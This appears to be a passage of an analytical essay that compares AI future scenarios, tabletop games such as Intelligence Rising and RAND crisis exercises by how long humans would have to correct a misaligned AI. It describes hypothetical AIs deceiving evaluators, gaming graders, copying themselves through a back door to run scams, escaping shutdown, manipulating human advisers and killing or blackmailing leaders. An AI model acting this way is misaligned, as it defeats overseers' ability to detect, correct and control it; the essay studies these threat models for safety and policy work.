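The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, varied its assumptions more systematically. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. By its own account, the Centre's team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI makes the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone knows how to give AI systems their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work.

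Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts, and the team revised the endings in response.

Two of the team's choices limit what the set can show about response windows. First, the team didn't include a separate question about whether takeoff would be sudden, with a developer going from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misalignment. The nine things it varied therefore don't include the speed that matters most for the length of the window. Second, the team dropped some futures for reasons unrelated to probability. For example, it excluded futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but nobody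 misuses them on a large scale, because stories about misuse would be more helpful to policymakers.

Three of the five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are particularly useful for comparison with *AI 2027*.

In **Take-off**, a small team at the leading company becomes uneasy in September 2027 because its AI systems almost never break a rule. The team suspects them of telling evaluators what they want to hear. The company's lie detectors can't confirm or rule this out, because they use older models as a baseline and those may have the same fault. Executives dismiss the concern, and employees who persist get poor performance reviews. Superintelligent systems go on sale in January 2029. By 2030 AI runs whole organisations, and human leaders mostly approve its recommendations. In one ending, most of the systems turn out to have been misaligned all along, and in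 early 2032 they kill or blackmail political leaders across the world within a day. In the other ending, the systems remain broadly friendly.

In **Diplomacy**, the first serious failure involves a much weaker system. A user tells Nova, a consumer assistant, to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova uses a back door it had earlier put into its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. The copies make about $140,000 before a nonprofit that investigates digital crime recognises Nova's writing style in the scam messages. The developer, the US military's cyber command and cloud providers quickly shut the copies down, and governments begin to take alignment seriously.

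The underlying problem takes much longer to solve. In Diplomacy's better ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model in October 2029 and have a reliable remedy for scheming six months later. In the worse ending, AI systems stop reasoning in readable language. A US–Chinese ban on releasing stronger models also keeps outside researchers from studying the systems they are trying to fix. By mid-2031 both governments are competing again.

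In **Plateau**, the slow case, larger models bring smaller and smaller gains, and AI agents still lose track of long tasks. Some learn to trick the software that grades them, but none is capable enough for this to become an emergency. In one ending, progress stalls and people have time to adapt. In the other, a last huge training run succeeds, a rival company matches it and publishes its model, and a research group removes the safeguards by December 2027. Criminals use the altered model for a wave of cyberattacks, and nobody can recall the published files. Slower progress gives people more time before a dangerous release, but it doesn't make the release easier to undo.

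| Scenario | Who finds the problem | Evidence | Time for correction | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Company researchers, with an older AI | Suspicious test results and probe readings | About three months | A committee vote, and whether Agent-4 submits |
| Competing AIs | Company researchers, then a rival's AI | The same kind of memo, then a disputed investigation | About two weeks at most before Agent-4 escapes | Agent-4's resistance, and an aligned rival |
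| Take-off | A small team inside the company | Behaviour that seems too good | 16 months to superintelligence, which the company doesn't use | Whether the AI systems happen to be friendly |
| Diplomacy | An outside nonprofit | Scam messages in a recognisable style | Copies shut down quickly; a remedy in about two and a half years, or not by mid-2031 | Progress in alignment research |
| Plateau | No comparable discovery | AI agents cheating on their tests | No clear deadline | Whether one last training run succeeds |

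### What the comparison can show

The table suggests that a long window is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. The company in Take-off has about five times as long before superintelligence as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, but does nothing with the time because it lacks convincing evidence. A feeling that the models are too perfect gives an executive very little to act on, so under a strict definition the company's response window hardly opens. In Diplomacy, the evidence is unmistakable because the misbehaving system is too weak to hide for long or do much damage.

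Researchers can therefore study whether AI systems will misbehave in obvious ways before they are capable enough to conceal it. If so, people might get a warning years before a dangerous system exists. If not, extra months may not help much. Researchers can also study whether a misaligned system would act as soon as it expected discovery, as in the competing-AIs scenario, or wait for the humans to decide. Acting immediately would shorten the time available for correction from months to days, even if AI progressed at the same speed.

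The scenarios also differ on how long a repair takes. Researchers take about four months to get from the memo to an aligned model in *AI 2027*, and about two and a half years to get from the Nova incident to a remedy in Diplomacy. A repair as slow as the one in Diplomacy would take far longer than the three months that *AI 2027* allows. Both durations are assumptions, but they show that informed people can disagree about repair times by a factor of seven or more.

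Pairs of endings that share a beginning are the easiest to interpret. Diplomacy's two endings have the same history until early 2029, so the difference has to come from what happens afterwards. But several things change at once, including how quickly alignment research advances and whether AI systems keep reasoning in readable language. Readable reasoning is also important to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Its role in both scenarios is a good reason to investigate it, but doesn't establish how much it matters.

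These scenarios influenced one another, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events of the competing-AIs scenario and commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts. The Centre's team also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and used *AI 2027* as a benchmark for computing power. Juijn in turn gave feedback on the competing-AIs scenario. In both *AI 2027* and Take-off, researchers become worried in September 2027, and both include a whistleblower who goes public. Several of the stories also end with rival AI systems building a shared successor to enforce a bargain between them. The competing-AIs scenario took this idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and its lead author says he doesn't know whether he lacked imagination or had found something real.

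Counting good and bad endings also doesn't show how likely they are, because writers can choose an ending for reasons other than its likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it. The competing-AIs scenario ends with a bargain that holds. Its author thinks the bargain could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the ending largely because it was easier to model.

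### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo propose a more practical use for scenarios, which they call scenario scrutiny. They ask anyone who recommends a policy to write a plausible story in which it helps. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. This can reveal that the policy depends on a technology that doesn't exist or on a government ignoring an obvious advantage.

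Their best example comes from a story they were planning, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this also changed which policies they considered urgent.

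In the published result, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If governments waited for evidence like the Agent-4 memo before starting, the three months in *AI 2027* would run out long before they finished. Scenario scrutiny is good at catching this kind of mistake because the writer of a dated story has to decide when the preparation happens.

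A scenario is a less reliable basis for rejecting a policy. Turner and Kokotajlo consider making AI companies legally liable for harm at the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must choose between using Agent-4 and losing its lead to China, and they find that liability makes no difference. That is probably right for that moment. But in the competing-AIs scenario, a commercial product kills four hospital patients several months earlier, and a liability law could make a company work harder to prevent that sort of harm. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that someone worried about a different danger could reasonably reject their scenario, and that liability might still be worthwhile as part of a larger package.

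Passing the test doesn't show that a policy will work, either. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid: a client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't hire the firm just because it has one. *AI 2040* is an example. By Alexander's account, it assumes that America will act wisely and then tries to portray every other country realistically. In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to speak for the project's modellers puts the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 at around 50%. On that estimate, a scenario in which the deal survives can be plausible and still leave out outcomes that are about as likely.

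Readers have found other weak points. One objected that real leaders often act on impulse, so a test that assumes self-interested behaviour would mislead. In the AI Futures Project's comments, someone replying for the project defended the assumption as a sanity check, saying that a plan can depend on a president behaving irrationally as long as its author explains why the president probably will. Another reader argued that scenarios assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to pause or enforce. In *AI 2027* a committee can stop Agent-4 by a majority vote, and in the competing-AIs scenario the President can order a stop. This matters for response windows because a writer who had to explain where that power came from, and whether the company would obey, might need to add weeks to the story.

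Richard Ngo, who gave the authors feedback on *AI 2040*, complained that it is hard to tell which events they recommend and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. According to Zvi, many other readers had the same difficulty.

A different response is to cover more futures in less detail. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that the earliest branches in the tree of possible futures deserve the most attention because they contain the most probability. For a response window, these would include whether the warning comes from a weak system or a strong one, and whether anybody outside the company sees it. A follow-up report from the Centre for Future Generations takes a similar approach. It uses the centre's scenarios to choose twenty policy options for Europe and warns against betting heavily on one outcome. A missing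 step, such as the verification technology, can still go unnoticed in a broad plan, so the two approaches work best together.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Adding an event to a story can't make it more probable, but often makes it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Yet the second group gave higher estimates.

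Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In its most famous problem, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Some critics reply that people take "likely" to mean something closer to "fits the description". Wording does affect the result. In another problem, about a health survey, the error became much less common when participants were asked how many people out of 100 belonged in each group. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly ask how many of 100 futures that begin like the story would include a leaked memo, and then how many would include both the leak and a vote to stop.

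Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then tended to think that candidate was more likely to win. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague, unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

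The second finding complicates scenario scrutiny, which treats difficulty in writing a successful story as a warning sign about the policy. The difficulty may come from a real obstacle, as it did with verification, or only from unfamiliarity, since a treaty that has no precedent is harder to picture than an arms race. Turner and Kokotajlo recognise the opposite danger, that writers will overrate a scenario because they have imagined it in detail, and recommend writing several with different starting conditions.

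Suppose that a recovery like the one in *AI 2027* has five steps: researchers notice the problem, news of it gets out, a committee votes to stop, the shutdown works, and the repair succeeds. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened (an invented figure), the whole recovery has about a 33% chance.

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Each step seems very likely, but the whole sequence has only a one-in-three chance of happening. The same arithmetic applies to scenarios that end in disaster, so it gives no reason to favour optimistic scenarios over pessimistic ones, or the reverse.

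The usual reply is that nobody expects the exact story to happen. A scenario stands for a class of similar futures, and many details could change without affecting the result. If no whistleblower leaks the memo, a regulator might demand to see it. Suppose that whenever one of the five steps fails, there is an even chance that something else does the same job. Each step then has a 90% chance of being filled somehow:

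0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The class of futures is almost twice as likely as the exact path. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, similarly says that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. Zvi adds that a future with no unlikely events would itself be very unlikely.

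The reply is a fair defence of *AI 2027* as a warning that a company might discover a misaligned system and have to decide quickly, but a much weaker defence of the three-month window. A substitution that preserves the ending can easily change the length of the window. For example, a regulator might take half a year to obtain a memo that a whistleblower could leak in a day. Allowing more variation within a class of scenarios makes the class more probable but less informative about how long people would have.

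## Free-play games: how rules, roles and start dates shape the outcome

In a free-play game, the players decide how a president or a chief executive reacts to bad news, so the result can surprise even the game's designers. The designers still choose the start date, the roles, how many months pass in each round and what makes an action succeed. These choices all affect how much time the players have to correct a misaligned system.

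### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project runs the same kind of game that it used while writing *AI 2027*. About a dozen people take part, and a session can last six hours or more. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the roles include the US government, China, the press and public, and both the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company. A facilitator guides the session and adjudicates.

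One player takes the part of the AIs. Steven Adler describes doing this in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, in a session that a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. Other players were the President and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. He rolled dice for its initial values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

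Rolling dice for the AI's values lets a group start playing without first agreeing on how likely misalignment is, but it also makes those values an input. If the AI turned out misaligned in eight sessions out of ten, that would mainly reflect the odds the designers had chosen. The AI's actions are an output, but they depend on a human player's imagination. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans, which suggests that the game is too easy for the humans. Adjudication can instead make it too hard for them, because a player can announce that the AI wins over a senator without finding the words to do it, and the facilitator may let the attempt succeed.

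Another participant was frustrated that the response to players' creative strategies depended on a game master's rushed calls. This matters most for moves that determine how much time there is to respond, such as an attempt to hide from an investigation or to shut down a datacentre. The game master has to guess how these would turn out because they have no precedents.

### Two games with opposite endings

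One player has described two of the group's games. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, which considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other players tried to act as they thought their characters would in real life, and the AIs won easily.

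The player's explanation is that the United States has more leverage because it has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can return to a race that it expects to win, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. A cautious China can lead in safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, and still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't take the danger seriously. In the game, China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

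This explanation is plausible, but the games may have differed in other ways too. The AI player draws new goals for each game, which can be good, bad or mixed, so the humans in the first game may have faced a friendlier AI. Different people may have played the main roles. The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, and if the first started earlier, part of its success was due to the extra time.

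The second game also shows how a response window can fail to open. Its AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they found nothing wrong. As the AIs became more capable, everyone with influence needed AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The player doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games. If they are less persuasive, people in a similar situation would keep their independent judgment for longer and have more time to respond. But the failure of the tests doesn't depend on how persuasive the AIs are. The player thinks good tests for power-seeking and persuasion barely exist, because realistic situations in which to run them are difficult to construct.

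### Start dates and clocks

Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively in the second game. But a late start rules out some of the most useful actions. A chip factory takes years to build, so a government with nine months can't use one to close a gap in computing power. If play had started three years before superintelligence, the same player with the same goals could have tried to build one. The game can show what these players did with nine months, but it can't establish how much time a government would have, because the nine months were set in advance.

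Organisers choose very different starting points. The Montréal session begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Parzival's Munich session, described in *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, starts in May 2027, and each month lasts ten minutes. If that game keeps to the dates in *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December, seven months after the start.

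7 months × 10 minutes = 70 minutes of play

People in *AI 2027* have three months in which they can still stop the misaligned system, and those months would take half an hour to play. If "a few months" means three, Adler's rounds ran at the same speed.

A clock like this distorts the time needed in both directions. A player representing a government can reach an agreement with the player representing China in ten minutes, while real diplomats might need a year. But a real president with a month could consult hundreds of experts, order an inspection and sleep on the decision, none of which a player can do in ten minutes with only the people in the room. Nobody can convert the minutes a group took into a forecast for a real government without knowing which effect is larger.

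Players can change the pace of events after the start. In the game with the cautious China, missile strikes on datacentres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's monthly chip production then made up a larger share of the total, so the island became even more important. The designers had set how fast AI would improve if nobody interfered, and the players decided whether to interfere. If a pause or an attack moves the closing date, that change is therefore a result of the players' choices, although the facilitator still has to judge how many months it gains.

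### One player for all the AIs

When one player controls all the AIs, they can easily cooperate. In an online discussion of the two games, a reader expected the real world to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because developers and users give copies of the same model different instructions. The reader worried that a game with only a few sets of goals would leave out most of this variety.

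A participant replied that the game did include many small groups of AIs, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The copies working for one American company made up 20% of all AIs at the start and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AI player also had AIs with different instructions come into conflict.

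That is a good answer if all copies of a company's AI want the same thing. If they don't, people might learn about a problem earlier, because one copy could report another or contradict it, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A game with two AI players who couldn't talk privately would be a simple way to explore this. Such a game would probably produce more warnings, but finding out whether real AIs would inform on each other requires experiments on AI systems.

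### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising has a longer history and more formal rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 participants in teams of two or three, though a few at conferences were large. Two teams represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

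Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and decides which research its AI staff will do. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Research follows a fixed technology tree with four levels, in which teams must complete earlier technologies to unlock later ones. The last level leads either to a general AI that pursues goals of its own or to a broad collection of AI services. The designers call both "radically transformative AI".

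The rules for players appear in a set of briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. A game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes. Each team has scores for its budget and for hard, soft and cyber power, which roughly mean military force, influence and hacking ability. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to resolve an action, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. At least one of a team's two actions must be public.

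A team wins in one of two ways:

- One of its scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- It develops transformative AI safely.

Everyone loses if somebody develops transformative AI without enough safety measures, or if a shared score for global stability falls to zero.

These conditions give every team a reason to accumulate power and to reach the end of the technology tree first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list resource accumulation and races between companies among their twelve recurring patterns. A few groups cooperated instead, but people who have just learned that they can win by getting ahead will usually try to do so. The races are therefore weak evidence that companies would race in reality, and the companies themselves provide better evidence of that.

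### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues name theft of model weights or research secrets by governments and companies among the most common events in all the games. Victims often found out only near the end that they had lost their lead. Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it.

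Governments were slow and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating many jobs. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Cooperation between states often led to better endings, especially when it started early. Last-minute negotiations usually failed to satisfy both sides. Only a few groups agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those games somebody usually cheated.

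Players were willing to pause AI development well before the end of the game, but not when they were about to win. Pausing before the last level of the technology tree often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic. No team that had reached transformative AI postponed its launch because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks.

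### Tracing the findings to the rules

Most findings about time have at least one rule that could have produced them.

| Finding | Rule that could have produced it | Change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | Each team has two policy actions every two years | Give governments four actions |
| A pause helps | The technology tree includes safety research that works | Let some safety research fail |
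| Nobody postpones the launch | The game is about to end, and a safe launch wins | Continue for an unknown number of rounds |
| Several teams finish together | All the teams climb the same four-level tree | Vary the length of the tree |
| America nationalises companies late, if at all | The facilitator may require extra dice rolls | Use the same rolls for both countries |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it cheats | Let players cheat only if they suggest it |

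Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. That general pattern was therefore built into the game, and only the players' failure to act early was a result of play.

The limit on actions makes even that failure hard to interpret. A government with two actions in two years might have to choose between regulating companies, responding to a cyberattack, negotiating with China and preparing for an election. The American team faces an election every second turn and sometimes uses all its actions trying to win it. A real government has thousands of officials and can do all four at once, if slowly. Research doesn't use up an action. Under the rules in the briefing slides, every team must assign all its researchers every turn, so technology advances by default, while policy changes only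 if a team uses an action on it.

The dice can add years. Suppose that an action succeeds if at least one of three dice shows a 5 or a 6. The number of dice and the need for only one success are invented here. Each die has a two-in-three chance of failing, so the chance of success is:

1 − (2/3)³ = 0.704

When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may add a second check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If that check also uses three dice, the chance of passing both is:

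0.704 × 0.704 = 0.50

A team that tries once a turn until it succeeds would need an average of 2.8 years with one check and 4 years with two. The second check reflects a reasonable belief about American politics, but the delay it causes is not new evidence about Congress. The games can show whether players start trying early enough to allow for that delay, and in these games they usually waited until near the end.

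The benefit of pausing also comes from the game's rules. Teams can research safety technologies, and a launch without enough of them ends in disaster, so a pause gives players time to complete the missing ones. This assumption is sensible for a teaching game, but in reality researchers might pause for two years and still not know how to align the system. The facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, so the value of a pause may have varied with the facilitator.

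Rules may also explain why nobody postponed a launch. If several teams have transformative AI, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure spoils the ending for everyone. Suppose that each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure). With two launches, the chance that both are safe is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

A team that holds back raises everyone's chance of a good ending from 49% to 70%, but it probably gives up its own chance to win. On the last turn, it also has no later round in which to benefit from the delay. Real companies face a milder version of this problem because, although a rival may launch first, they expect to exist the following year. If players still refused to wait when the game might continue for another three rounds, competition would look like a more likely cause of their refusal than the approaching end of the session.

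### Why a two-year turn hides the response window

Each turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years, so the three-month response window in *AI 2027* is one-eighth of a turn. All the teams choose their actions at once, so a government that discovers a problem during one turn can't respond until the next.

The game also has no separate stage in which people discover that a finished system is misaligned and try to repair it. When a team launches a system, dice and the facilitator's judgment determine whether it is safe, and that decides the ending. The 43 games therefore offer almost no direct evidence about how long people would have to respond after such a discovery. They are more relevant to the years before it, when governments can still prepare verification methods, security and agreements. The AI Futures Project's monthly clock is much better suited to studying a sudden discovery, but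 sessions that start a few months before superintelligence leave out most of the preparation.

A longer game could use both time scales, moving in yearly steps while little is happening and in weekly steps after the first warning. Players would then enter the crisis with only the institutions they had built in earlier rounds.

### The designers' choice of speed

Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimate because they wanted players to experience what faster-than-expected progress would be like. A shorter timeline also kept the political situation familiar, since few people can convincingly play a president in 2060. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they never meant to persuade players that this speed was accurate, but by 2024 they had concluded that it was closer to reality than their original estimates. They add that experts and professional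 forecasters had also underestimated progress.

This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the game because its technology moves too quickly. It supports the early levels of the technology tree, which players reach years before transformative AI, but it doesn't show how long the last step takes. Even if AI reached the final level on the exact date given in a game, that date would still be an input chosen by the designers. They would have made a good forecast, but the players would have contributed nothing to it.

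The speed of the game also affects how players behave. Avin and colleagues noticed that new AI technologies could give players more options than they could think through. Some players chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues accept that this is partly an artefact of the game but suspect that real decision makers could have the same trouble if AI speeds up research. A slower version with the same number of options per turn would help show whether the speed or the number of options overwhelmed players.

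### Who played and who kept the records

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and supplied the observations. They wrote the paper with a fourth author, who led the discussion of their experiences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators could steer a story, intentionally or not. The three also exchanged lessons over the years, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

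The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also written a client report for about a quarter of the games. Much of the other evidence depends on memory, and memorable games, such as ones that ended in a nuclear attack, may have had too much influence. The paper mostly describes frequencies with phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games". The finding that no team postponed a launch is more reliable than these estimates, because a single exception would have been easy to remember.

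Participants came mainly through word of mouth in networks interested in AI strategy and risk. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The designers see this recruitment as an advantage because at least 39 of the 43 games included people with some expert knowledge, which made the players' actions more realistic. But people who already care about AI safety may be unusually quick to raise it. In almost every game someone became a champion of safety, and a real cabinet meeting may not include such a person.

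The players portrayed some roles badly. Most came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The Chinese teams often acted more consistently and responsibly than the American ones, but this may only show how Western players with little inside knowledge of Chinese politics imagine China. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other after an election. This weakness could matter a lot, because in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher names the party in power in the United States as one of the biggest influences on a game.

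Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer several of these objections. They include only a few actors because power over AI is concentrated, and because their early experiments with other teams showed that players who neither conducted AI research nor had direct authority over it rarely changed the outcome. They think players portray Republican presidents in widely varying ways because it is uncertain what such a president would do. Most importantly, they built the game mainly for teaching. A teaching game can exaggerate a danger so that people notice it, much as flight simulators have more engine failures than real flights, but this makes the game a poor basis for estimating how often the danger would occur in reality.

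They also concede that the game handles some things poorly. For example, it treats start-ups as occasional shocks, although small companies had developed many of the most innovative systems. They would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare the results.

### What players leave out

A player who represents a government can order an AI company to stop just by saying so. In reality, officials would have to find legal authority for the order, lawyers would object, agencies would disagree about who was in charge, and the company might go to court. These obstacles usually slow the response, although they can also stop a leader from acting on a mistake. An extra dice roll can represent the delay, but the player doesn't have to deal with the people who cause it.

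A real safety researcher who accuses their company of building a dangerous system might lose a salary, valuable shares and friends, while someone playing that role in a game risks none of these. The Take-off scenario could include that kind of pressure in its story, but it is hard to make a player feel it. Games may therefore make the time between the first suspicion and the first formal warning look too short.

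In a real crisis, someone who might be responsible for millions of deaths could hesitate longer than a player would, or act at once on evidence that a player would want to discuss. The effect of fatigue is easier to predict. Axios reports that a full game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours. A response window of three months would mean weeks of short nights, bad news and arguments with the same people. By the tenth week, real decision makers would probably make worse decisions than players do in their fourth hour.

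Instructions can also change how players behave. In the early unstructured games that became Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not overly cautious, and to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This makes games more varied, but a bold shutdown order may reflect the instructions as much as the player's judgment.

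Even a brief role assignment can change how people judge evidence. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who saw the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they had received. A player who represents a company may therefore actually come to see a warning as less serious than the player who represents the government does. That makes games useful for learning what the two sides would argue about. It is much harder to learn from them how long the argument would last, because the players know they have to finish by a set time.

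### Changing one rule at a time

Organisers could separate the effects of the rules from the effects of players' behaviour by randomly assigning groups to play with either two or four government actions per turn. If governments with four actions dealt with problems before they became serious, the limit on actions would explain much of the slowness of governments with two. If they spent the extra actions on elections and on problems that had already appeared, the players' priorities would be the better explanation.

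The comparison between the cautious United States and the cautious China needs four versions, because the country and the start date may both matter:

| | Nine months before superintelligence | Three years before |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious United States | Version A | Version B |
| Cautious China | Version C | Version D |

All four versions would give the AI the same goals. If the humans won A and B but lost C and D, American leverage would explain the result and an earlier start wouldn't help China. If they won B and D but lost A and C, the start date would be the main cause. If they lost only C, that would mean China needs more time than the United States. Each version should be played more than once, since a single persuasive player can decide the result. The same facilitator should run all four versions or follow written rules for the most important judgments.

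Playing four versions five times each would take 20 sessions. With ten players at five hours each, that is 1,000 hours of players' time. Shorter games would reduce that total, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising further without success.

Some of the material for a comparison may already exist. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising for different audiences, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one rule. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. Government players had often struggled to think of good policies, so comparing games with and without the tree might show whether they were slow because they had to invent policies themselves. But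 the people who played after 2023 also knew more about AI than earlier players, so a fair test would need new groups, half of them without the tree.

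## Crisis exercises with government officials

The players in free-play games are mostly people interested in AI who stand in for presidents and chief executives. RAND tries to recruit people who have held senior government jobs or worked for someone who did, and puts them in a crisis it has scripted in advance. Its exercises are therefore better evidence than free-play games of what experienced officials would want to know in an AI emergency, but worse evidence of how much time those officials would have.

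### The Day After format

RAND calls these exercises "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main US departments and agencies agree on what to recommend to the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Participants speak for their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

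Each session has two turns, and RAND writes both in advance. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, participants ask questions, and the group discusses courses of action that its imaginary staff has prepared. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The facilitator then asks participants what they think of their first decisions. In some sessions they also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

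Notetakers record the discussion. Later, analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes from several runs, looking for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans that should be written before a real crisis.

RAND keeps the sessions short so that it can run them many times with different kinds of people. The cost is that nobody gets to say much. With 14 participants, an equal share of the two hours would be:

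120 minutes ÷ 14 = about 8½ minutes each

The briefings use up some of that time. A group can identify a problem in the time left, but it can't work through the details of a solution.

### The Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, and participants assume that technology and world politics have barely changed.

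In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and the government can't tell who is responsible.

The second turn is set one week later. The government now knows that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The committee reviews its earlier advice and decides what to recommend now.

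The four groups were very different:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

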